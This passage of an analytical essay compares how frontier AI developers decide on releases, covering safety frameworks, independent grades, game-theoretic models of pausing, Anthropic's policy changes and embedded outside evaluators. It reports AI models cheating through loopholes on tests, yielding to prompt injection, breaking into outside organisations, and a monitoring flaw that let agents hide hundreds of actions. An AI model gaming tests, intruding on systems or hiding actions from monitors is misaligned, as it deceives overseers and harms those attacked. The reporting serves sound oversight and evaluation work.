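| Release bar | The company must explain whether benefits justify risks | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case must be adequate for each critical level the model has reached |
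| Final decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust approval in some cases | Company leadership, advised by a safety group; a board committee can delay release | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Outside review | Comments from trusted outsiders on most risk reports; a yearly check on procedure | Outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it | At the company's discretion |
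| After launch | A new risk report every three to six months | Continued monitoring and upkeep of safeguards | Updates to the safety case and safeguards as evidence changes |

In their frameworks, the three companies agree most closely on which risks matter. All three test whether their models can help with weapons, hack or speed up AI research. They differ on manipulation. Google has a threshold for it, while OpenAI handles it under other policies. A model that is unusually good at changing people's minds could therefore trigger a formal review at Google but not under OpenAI's framework.

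No row of the table contains a number for acceptable risk. The words "justify", "sufficiently" and "adequate" leave the decision to whoever applies them, so the row on decision-makers is important. At each company, the decision-makers work for the developer or sit on a body it created. Outsiders can criticise a decision or supply evidence, but they cannot stop a release under any of the three frameworks.

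The bars also differ in whether a model's benefits count. Anthropic's allows benefits to count in favour of release, so a riskier model could pass if it were useful enough. OpenAI's wording is about how far safeguards reduce the risk, so a very useful model gets no extra allowance. In practice the difference may be smaller, because people judging whether a risk is "sufficiently" low probably have the benefits in mind.

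### What independent ratings add

The Future of Life Institute's index is the newest broad comparison of developers. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, using public documents and the companies' own answers to a survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They used 37 indicators in six areas. These are the overall grades from July 2026, with the two areas closest to release decisions:

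| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have the same grade for risk assessment, which is consistent with developers carrying out much the same steps. The bottom five are far behind. Consensus on practice therefore looks strong among the top three, but much weaker across all the companies whose models people can use.

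Part of that gap may reflect differences in what developers disclose. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and all four finished in the bottom five. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach, which is to publish models for people to download and modify. That objection is fair for measures of monitoring but less convincing for risk assessment, which a developer can do before publishing a model.

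eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warned that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs. They also do not show which companies have the strictest standards for release, since a company could write a detailed framework, test thoroughly, publish everything and still accept more risk than a secretive rival.

### How often released models cheat

Tests of the models offer a more direct comparison. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, which also attacked Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, launched a public tracker with 17 measures of safety. One is how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent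 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

All of these models had passed whatever checks their developers required. Their rates of misbehaviour differ far too much to be due to chance, even with only 25 scenarios, though a different set of scenarios could easily change the order of the models near the top. Users of two released and tested products can therefore face very different rates of the same misbehaviour.

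It is harder to infer from a model's score how much cheating its developer would tolerate, because the score only sets a minimum. Suppose every developer had a limit for cheating and measured it exactly as Gray Swan did. Google's limit would have to be at least 62.8%, because it released Gemini 3.8 Flash with that score. OpenAI's score of 0.8% reveals very little, because its model would pass whether the limit was 1% or 50%.

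The supposition is also doubtful, because Google may have no limit for this behaviour, may have used a test on which the model did better, or may not have known. None of the three frameworks above has a risk category for cheating on ordinary tasks. A high rate of cheating is a nuisance in a program that drafts reports but a serious danger in one that runs a company's network, so a single percentage does not measure how dangerous the cheating is.

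Google's results on prompt injection, which the tracker also measures, show how misleading one test can be. Its Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, giving in within 15 attacks only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3%, although Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's tests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was next at 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Google therefore has both the model with the worst cheating rate and the two that best resist hidden instructions. These are different models, so Google may have improved between them or prioritized one problem over the other.

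Two tests of cheating can give different results for the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That is nearly three times Gray Swan's figure. A developer with a limit of 5% would have released Opus 5.5 based on Gray Swan's test but held it back based on CheatBench. On both tests, Anthropic's models ranked towards the honest end and xAI's towards the dishonest end, with Grok at 78% on CheatBench. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that simple instructions, such as telling a model to do its own work, can sometimes limit cheating. The rate people encounter in practice therefore depends partly on the company that builds the product.

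OpenAI's low figure is consistent with its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, though cheating on a task and misreporting work are different faults. Outside testers would need to score the models a developer rejected as well as those it released to learn what that developer considers unacceptable in a model, but they almost never get access to the rejected ones.

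## Why agreement is hard to reach

Two developers can follow the same steps and still make opposite decisions about a release, because they may value different things or interpret the same limited evidence differently. Even if they agree about the danger, both may release anyway because each fears that the other will release first.

All three causes appear in Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's case against halting AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The first argument concerns competition, the weight he gives the second depends on his values, and the third depends on how he reads the evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted him to say whether he would favour a pause that bound every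 relevant party. If he would, competition is the main obstacle and a treaty might remove it; otherwise, a treaty would not resolve his objection.

### Different values

People can disagree about whether to release a model even when they agree on its risks and the developer has no competitors. Suppose only one company in the world can build frontier models, and everyone accepts the same estimates for its next release. On average the model would prevent more deaths than it caused, but it would add a small chance of an attack that kills a million people. Someone who judges by the expected number of lives saved would release it. Someone else might refuse because the million people never agreed to the risk, or because a society might not recover from losing so many at once. Neither more testing nor an agreement between developers would settle this disagreement.

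People also disagree about who has the right to decide how much risk is acceptable, and even perfect measurement of the risks would not settle that. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argued that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee risk thresholds, because the risks fall on everyone. It was written shortly after Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning level for help with cyberattacks. Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objected that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts, and doubted that an oversight body under industry influence would solve this.

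### Governing models or their uses

People also disagree about whether rules should apply to models or to what people do with them. In June 2026 Amodei argued for regulating models, which he compared to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wanted rules like the US Federal Aviation Administration's, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. The alternative is to let developers release general-purpose tools, but regulate the hospitals, banks and employers that apply them and punish people who commit crimes with these tools.

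The case for regulating uses is that the danger depends heavily on the setting. A program that helps people write novels and one that screens job applicants may run on the same model, and no test before launch can cover every such product. In Anthropic's tests, one model handled harmful requests better on the company's website than through the API without added instructions. A rule that keeps a model off the market also denies it to everyone who would have used it harmlessly.

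However, rules on use do not cover every harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, there was no outside customer whose conduct a regulator could have governed. Regulators also cannot easily see what someone does with downloaded weights on a private machine.

Whether to withhold a model also depends on how much harm its users could do. Suppose ten of a model's 10 million users commit frauds that cost their victims $10,000 each, or $100,000 in total. Courts can punish the fraudsters and order them to repay the money, so withholding the model from 10 million people to prevent the frauds would be disproportionate. If one of the ten could instead build a weapon that kills 10,000 people, no punishment afterwards would be adequate. Many people would accept both conclusions and still disagree about the cases in between, such as a model that makes identity theft much easier, partly because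 they value the freedom to use general tools differently.

Regulators can use more than one approach. Aviation authorities, for example, certify aircraft and license pilots. Amodei wants rules on models in addition to ordinary liability for harm, and does not think complying with the rules should protect a company from being sued.

### Different readings of thin evidence

Anthropic and METR, a non-profit evaluator, disagreed about the evidence on one of Anthropic's thresholds, which applies if AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to an unredacted version of the report, calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

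METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold. METR sells no rival model and was applying the same threshold, so neither competition nor a stricter view of acceptable risk explains the difference. The difference was also narrow, as most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. An estimate only 1.5% below the threshold, based on incomplete data, cannot show whether the models crossed it.

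The evidence about biological weapons has a wider gap. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It also cannot argue strongly that the risk is high, because passing those tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

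Competition limits the evidence that outsiders can see. When Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold after all, it relied on its expectations of future models. METR listed such forecasts among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have the company's conclusion but not much of the evidence for it.

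### Competition between developers that agree

Competition can lead companies to release a model early even when they agree on values and evidence. Two companies could accept the same level of risk, see the same test results, and both believe that waiting six months would be safer. Either might still release at once if it expected the other to.

In a 2026 open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond human understanding or control. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed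 the letter.

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework accounts for this problem by allowing the company to relax its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

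### The marginal-risk problem

A developer in a race may argue that its model adds little danger because other models already pose the same risk. Whether this argument is good depends on how the risks combine.

Suppose five developers each run a 1% chance a year of accidentally causing a catastrophe, and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one developer withdraws, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Withdrawing removes almost all the risk that developer was adding, so it can't justify continuing on the grounds that its rivals would continue anyway.

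Misuse can work differently. Suppose a single group wants to build a weapon, and any of the five models would help it equally well. The group has a 1% chance of success each year if it can use at least one of them, and almost none otherwise. If one developer withdraws its model, the group uses another and the risk stays at about 1%, though it might fall slightly if the remaining models are less capable or better guarded. Each developer can truthfully claim that withdrawing alone would change almost nothing. But if all five keep their models available for that reason, they leave in place a risk that they could have almost eliminated by withdrawing together.

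Most developers face a mixture of separate and shared risks. If five developers each have a 0.5% chance of an accident and share a single 0.5% risk of misuse, the total risk is about 3.0%. If one withdraws, the total falls to 2.5%, because its accident risk is gone but the shared misuse risk remains.

The marginal-risk argument is much weaker for accidents than for misuse. OpenAI's own models caused the break-in at Hugging Face, so the company could have prevented it by holding them back. The argument is stronger for the software flaws that Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5, since less capable models could find them too. It fails for a model well ahead of its competitors, because anyone who wants to misuse it has no equivalent model to use instead.

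In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a marginal risk analysis is an argument that the company's systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. Calling those risks unavoidable assumes that rivals would continue even if Anthropic stopped. If they would stop too, the risks are avoidable and the analysis understates the importance of Anthropic's choice. However, if Anthropic relies on this argument when risk across the industry is high, the policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

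### Waiting as a game

Game theory can show when a developer should expect its rivals to hold back. Suppose developers A and B each have a model ready and must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to wait for better safeguards or release now. Each outcome is worth a number of points to each developer, covering everything that developer cares about, including money and safety.

| | B waits | B releases |
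|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A releases | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 2 each |

Both developers do best if both wait, but a developer that waits alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will wait. A's expected payoffs are:

- waiting: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- releasing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Waiting is at least as good as releasing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least two thirds. If A thinks B is 60% likely to wait, waiting is worth 2.4 points and releasing 2.6. A then releases, even though it would prefer that both wait and thinks B probably will. At 70%, waiting is worth 2.8 and releasing 2.7, so A waits.

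Game theorists call this an assurance game. In its two stable outcomes, either both wait or both release. Which one occurs depends on whether each side trusts the other to wait, and trust is harder with more rivals. If A has four rivals and would gain nothing from waiting if any of them released, waiting is worthwhile for A only when the chance that all four wait is at least two thirds. If the rivals decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be just over 90% likely to wait.

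If the payoff for releasing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to launch wins most of the market, releasing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than the 4*p* from waiting, however likely B is to wait. Even if A is certain that B will wait, it gets 5 for releasing and 4 for waiting. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers release and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each would get if both waited. Assurances that the other will wait don't change this outcome. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty of more than one point for releasing alone.

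Some rivals may not want everyone to wait. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite, believes that some companies close to the frontier would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. If such a company would get 1 point when everyone waits and 2 when everyone releases, it has no reason to seek an agreement to wait.

### Anthropic's move to conditional commitments

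Until February 2026, Anthropic's default was not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a public commitment.

Anthropic widened the exception to its restrictions over time. In 2023 it could loosen them only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. From the second version of its policy, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own added risk would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

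Williams and Freund explain that before the version of 24 February 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards for future models and would lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker promises and will add to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The company did not lower its existing safeguards. But a security standard meant to stop governments from stealing model weights is now a recommendation for the whole industry instead of one of Anthropic's own commitments.

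Anthropic's main justification was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. It also cited the ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that a single company might be unable to build. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for securing model weights as "currently not possible".

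Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists an appendix that ties three commitments to what competitors do. The later July version applies the first two to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
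| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic promises to wait when no rival can release soon, or when it has good evidence that its rivals are being careful. It does not promise to wait in a close race against companies whose safeguards it cannot assess. Mistrust does the most damage in such a race, which may also be the usual situation. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

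It is also uncertain whether Anthropic has any highly capable models, since it does not consider its newest, Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold. The commitment for a company in the lead also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so it could apply before such a model exists, but only if there were clear evidence that competitors were not close behind.

### Did Anthropic break its promises?

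In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, and of making future coordination between companies and governments harder. An exception in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a competitor had crossed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz argued that the new policy let Anthropic cross one first. He gave the company credit for announcing the change before having to act on it. In a second post two days later, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

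Anthropic had faced a similar charge before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. It had not done so in the way it promised when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the abilities that would call for the fourth level. The original promise also covered tests for warning signs, which the newer policy did not set out in detail.

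In a defence he presented as his personal view, Karnofsky said the policy was meant to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He said a voluntary pause by one company was not among the main goals. He had helped to develop the idea with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself, and he took significant responsibility for the change.

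Karnofsky also argued that a rigid promise can force a company into the wrong action when circumstances change. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to protect models that reached the higher levels against state-backed attackers. He thought it could not do this in time without pausing, potentially for years. Staff therefore faced strong pressure to conclude that models had not reached those levels, though he did not think their decisions had been unreasonable. He expected that if Anthropic paused alone while the evidence was still ambiguous, it would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

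Karnofsky thought it was better to rewrite the policy early than to wait until the last moment and use the exception. If Anthropic had waited, other companies might have learned that they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, and cited Anthropic's work against jailbreaks as an example of what such a goal could accomplish. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a list of these goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Karnofsky conceded that a company with enough flexibility to do the right thing could also use it to do nothing.

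This defends the new policy well but only partly answers the charge. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the implied promise to pause has a complaint even if the new policy is better. Broken promises also affect later negotiations. In the game above, a fall in trust from 70% to 60% is enough to make a company release instead of wait. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

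### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

For most of 2026, Anthropic called for joint restraint but was more cautious about acting alone. On 5 June it published a paper proposing that frontier developers slow down together, and four days later it released Fable 5, according to The Next Web. In July it reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

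Anthropic then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

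In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. He thought common limits on the pace of AI would need coordination across the industry, some of it legally difficult without government support. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had gone further on its own.

| What Anthropic delayed | Scope | Timing |
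|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The next model | Moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks |
| General release | New frontier models | Paused shortly before the announcement |
| Full internal deployment | One frontier model | Pushed back |
| Use of new models to build their successors | Any new advanced model | A wait of 14 days |

Anthropic will extend the pre-training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January, according to a Reuters story carried by Global News. Neither that story nor Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* gives an end date for the release pause. The pause applies to new models, so Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released three weeks earlier, stayed on sale. It also seems to allow limited launches to vetted partners, because it covers general release.

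Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the pre-training delay. Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to security and alignment and set up computing systems that would better protect its model weights from theft. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

These were acts of unilateral restraint, because Anthropic did not make them depend on its competitors. Amodei called the delays costly. A six-week delay uses up about half the lead of a developer that is three months ahead of its nearest rival. But Anthropic had just launched its newest models, which made it easier to wait. Investors did not seem alarmed either. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, though the rise may have had other causes.

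Anthropic also adopted a much shorter wait than Amodei wanted from the industry. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors, while Anthropic chose 14. Anthropic's 5.2 models launched ten weeks after the system card for its 5.1 models. A 14-day wait takes up a fifth of that interval, but 60 days would take up most of it and 90 days would exceed it, so under the longer rule a new model could contribute little or nothing to a successor released on that schedule. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time. The gap between the two figures may roughly indicate how much further he would go if his competitors had to do the same.

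A short delay also makes it less risky to be the first to wait. Suppose waiting alone in the original game is worth 1.5 points instead of 0, because the developer soon catches up, and the other payoffs stay the same. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival waits is at least one third, instead of two thirds. But a short delay improves safety less. In September, Amodei estimated that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about an eighth of a year.

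Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will change what its rivals do. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies often become much more interested in the same practices. He calls this a race to the top and believes it works best when Anthropic is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this influence does not justify speeding up the field, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

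In September, OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so Anthropic had at least some reason to think a rival might wait too. Anthropic's decision in January will be a harder test, because its competitors may have released newer models by then and each further week of delay will hurt it more.

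## How evaluators, shared measures and standards could settle norms

Developers can narrow some of their disagreements without waiting for a law by letting outsiders examine their evidence, agreeing on common ways to measure danger and ability, and adopting written technical standards. Outside evaluators help most when only the company has seen the evidence or when people doubt its interpretation. Shared measures help most when companies would hold back if they could tell that their rivals were doing the same. Neither evaluators nor shared measures can determine how much risk is tolerable, and a standard could include that level only after people had agreed on it.

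### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to some of the systems and people that its own safety staff rely on. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and to publish their conclusions.

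Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. The company generally withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

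Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in that tier.

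An earlier METR study of Anthropic, separate from the embedded programme, shows how much redactions can hide. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence showed.

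Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. That argument is fair for evidence about acceleration, because some of that evidence describes techniques that work, but it would be a poor reason to hide how often a model had escaped from its sandbox.

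METR's access let it contradict Anthropic by concluding that the company's public August report understated the acceleration overall. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Banks cannot choose their examiners, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. A bank regulator can also order changes, while METR can only publish what it finds.

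### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The company had finished a small trial a month earlier. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on computers that never left the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions.

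OpenAI received a 61-page report on the trial, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The company said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

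| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR had proposed; the scope of a second study is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
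| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and lets Apollo explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

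Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

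Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission, because outsiders who read a company's safety framework have no other way to find out whether the company follows it.

### The dismissed researchers

On 9 October, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

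The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Mowshowitz reports that all three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that week, and that no colleague could explain why they had to after the promise.

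These accounts do not establish whether the researchers broke a clear rule. A company has to be able to punish someone who leaks trade secrets, even to a trusted outsider. Either way, an employee who noticed something alarming in November had a new reason to hesitate before telling an assessor. The three researchers warned in a letter that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

A written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would reduce this problem. OpenAI's approved list is restrictive, but the people on it know they may talk. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team as colleagues leaves more to each employee's judgement and probably gets METR more information.

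### Which disputes evaluators can end

An evaluator can settle a factual dispute if it sees enough of the evidence and both sides trust it. It can also get a company to change its account. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. The second reflected changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Irene Solaiman argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second evaluator can use a repeatable test to check the first evaluator's results, which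 is particularly useful when the public cannot see the underlying data.

Evaluators could also reduce mistrust between competitors. Anthropic promises to match its rivals' safety efforts only when it has strong evidence of what those efforts are, and it often lacks that evidence. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle announce that each had met a particular condition without revealing either company's secrets. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for protecting such information, and staff refer to unreleased models by codenames. But METR's current project at OpenAI concerns a single training run, which is too narrow a basis for judging the company's safety overall.

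Disputes about values would remain, since someone can accept an evaluator's finding that a risk is low and still oppose the release.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

When the US government and Anthropic argued over Fable 5 in June, they had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic wants other companies to share a scale based on the four factors it already uses to grade jailbreaks: how much ability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use in a real attack and how easy it is to discover.

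A method that gets a model to write working attacks on almost any program would rank higher on at least three of the four factors than one that gets it to point out a few known flaws in one program. If the government and Anthropic had both rated Amazon's method, they could have found out whether they disagreed about what it did or about how to respond to it. They would still have had to decide whether a jailbreak of that rank justified withdrawing the model.

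Jailbreak ratings would also go out of date. Techzine notes that even Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could find the same flaws as Fable. A jailbreak adds little to an attacker's abilities if a free model already offers the same help, so its rating should fall as open models improve.

Techzine considers the factors sensible but doubts that the scale will spread widely. Anthropic did not name OpenAI as a partner, and Chinese developers have little reason to follow an American framework. The site also worries that a company that writes its industry's rules can tilt them in its own favour. Anthropic could address this by handing the scale to a neutral body, as happened with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A non-profit called FIRST maintains that system.

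### Limits tied to perplexity

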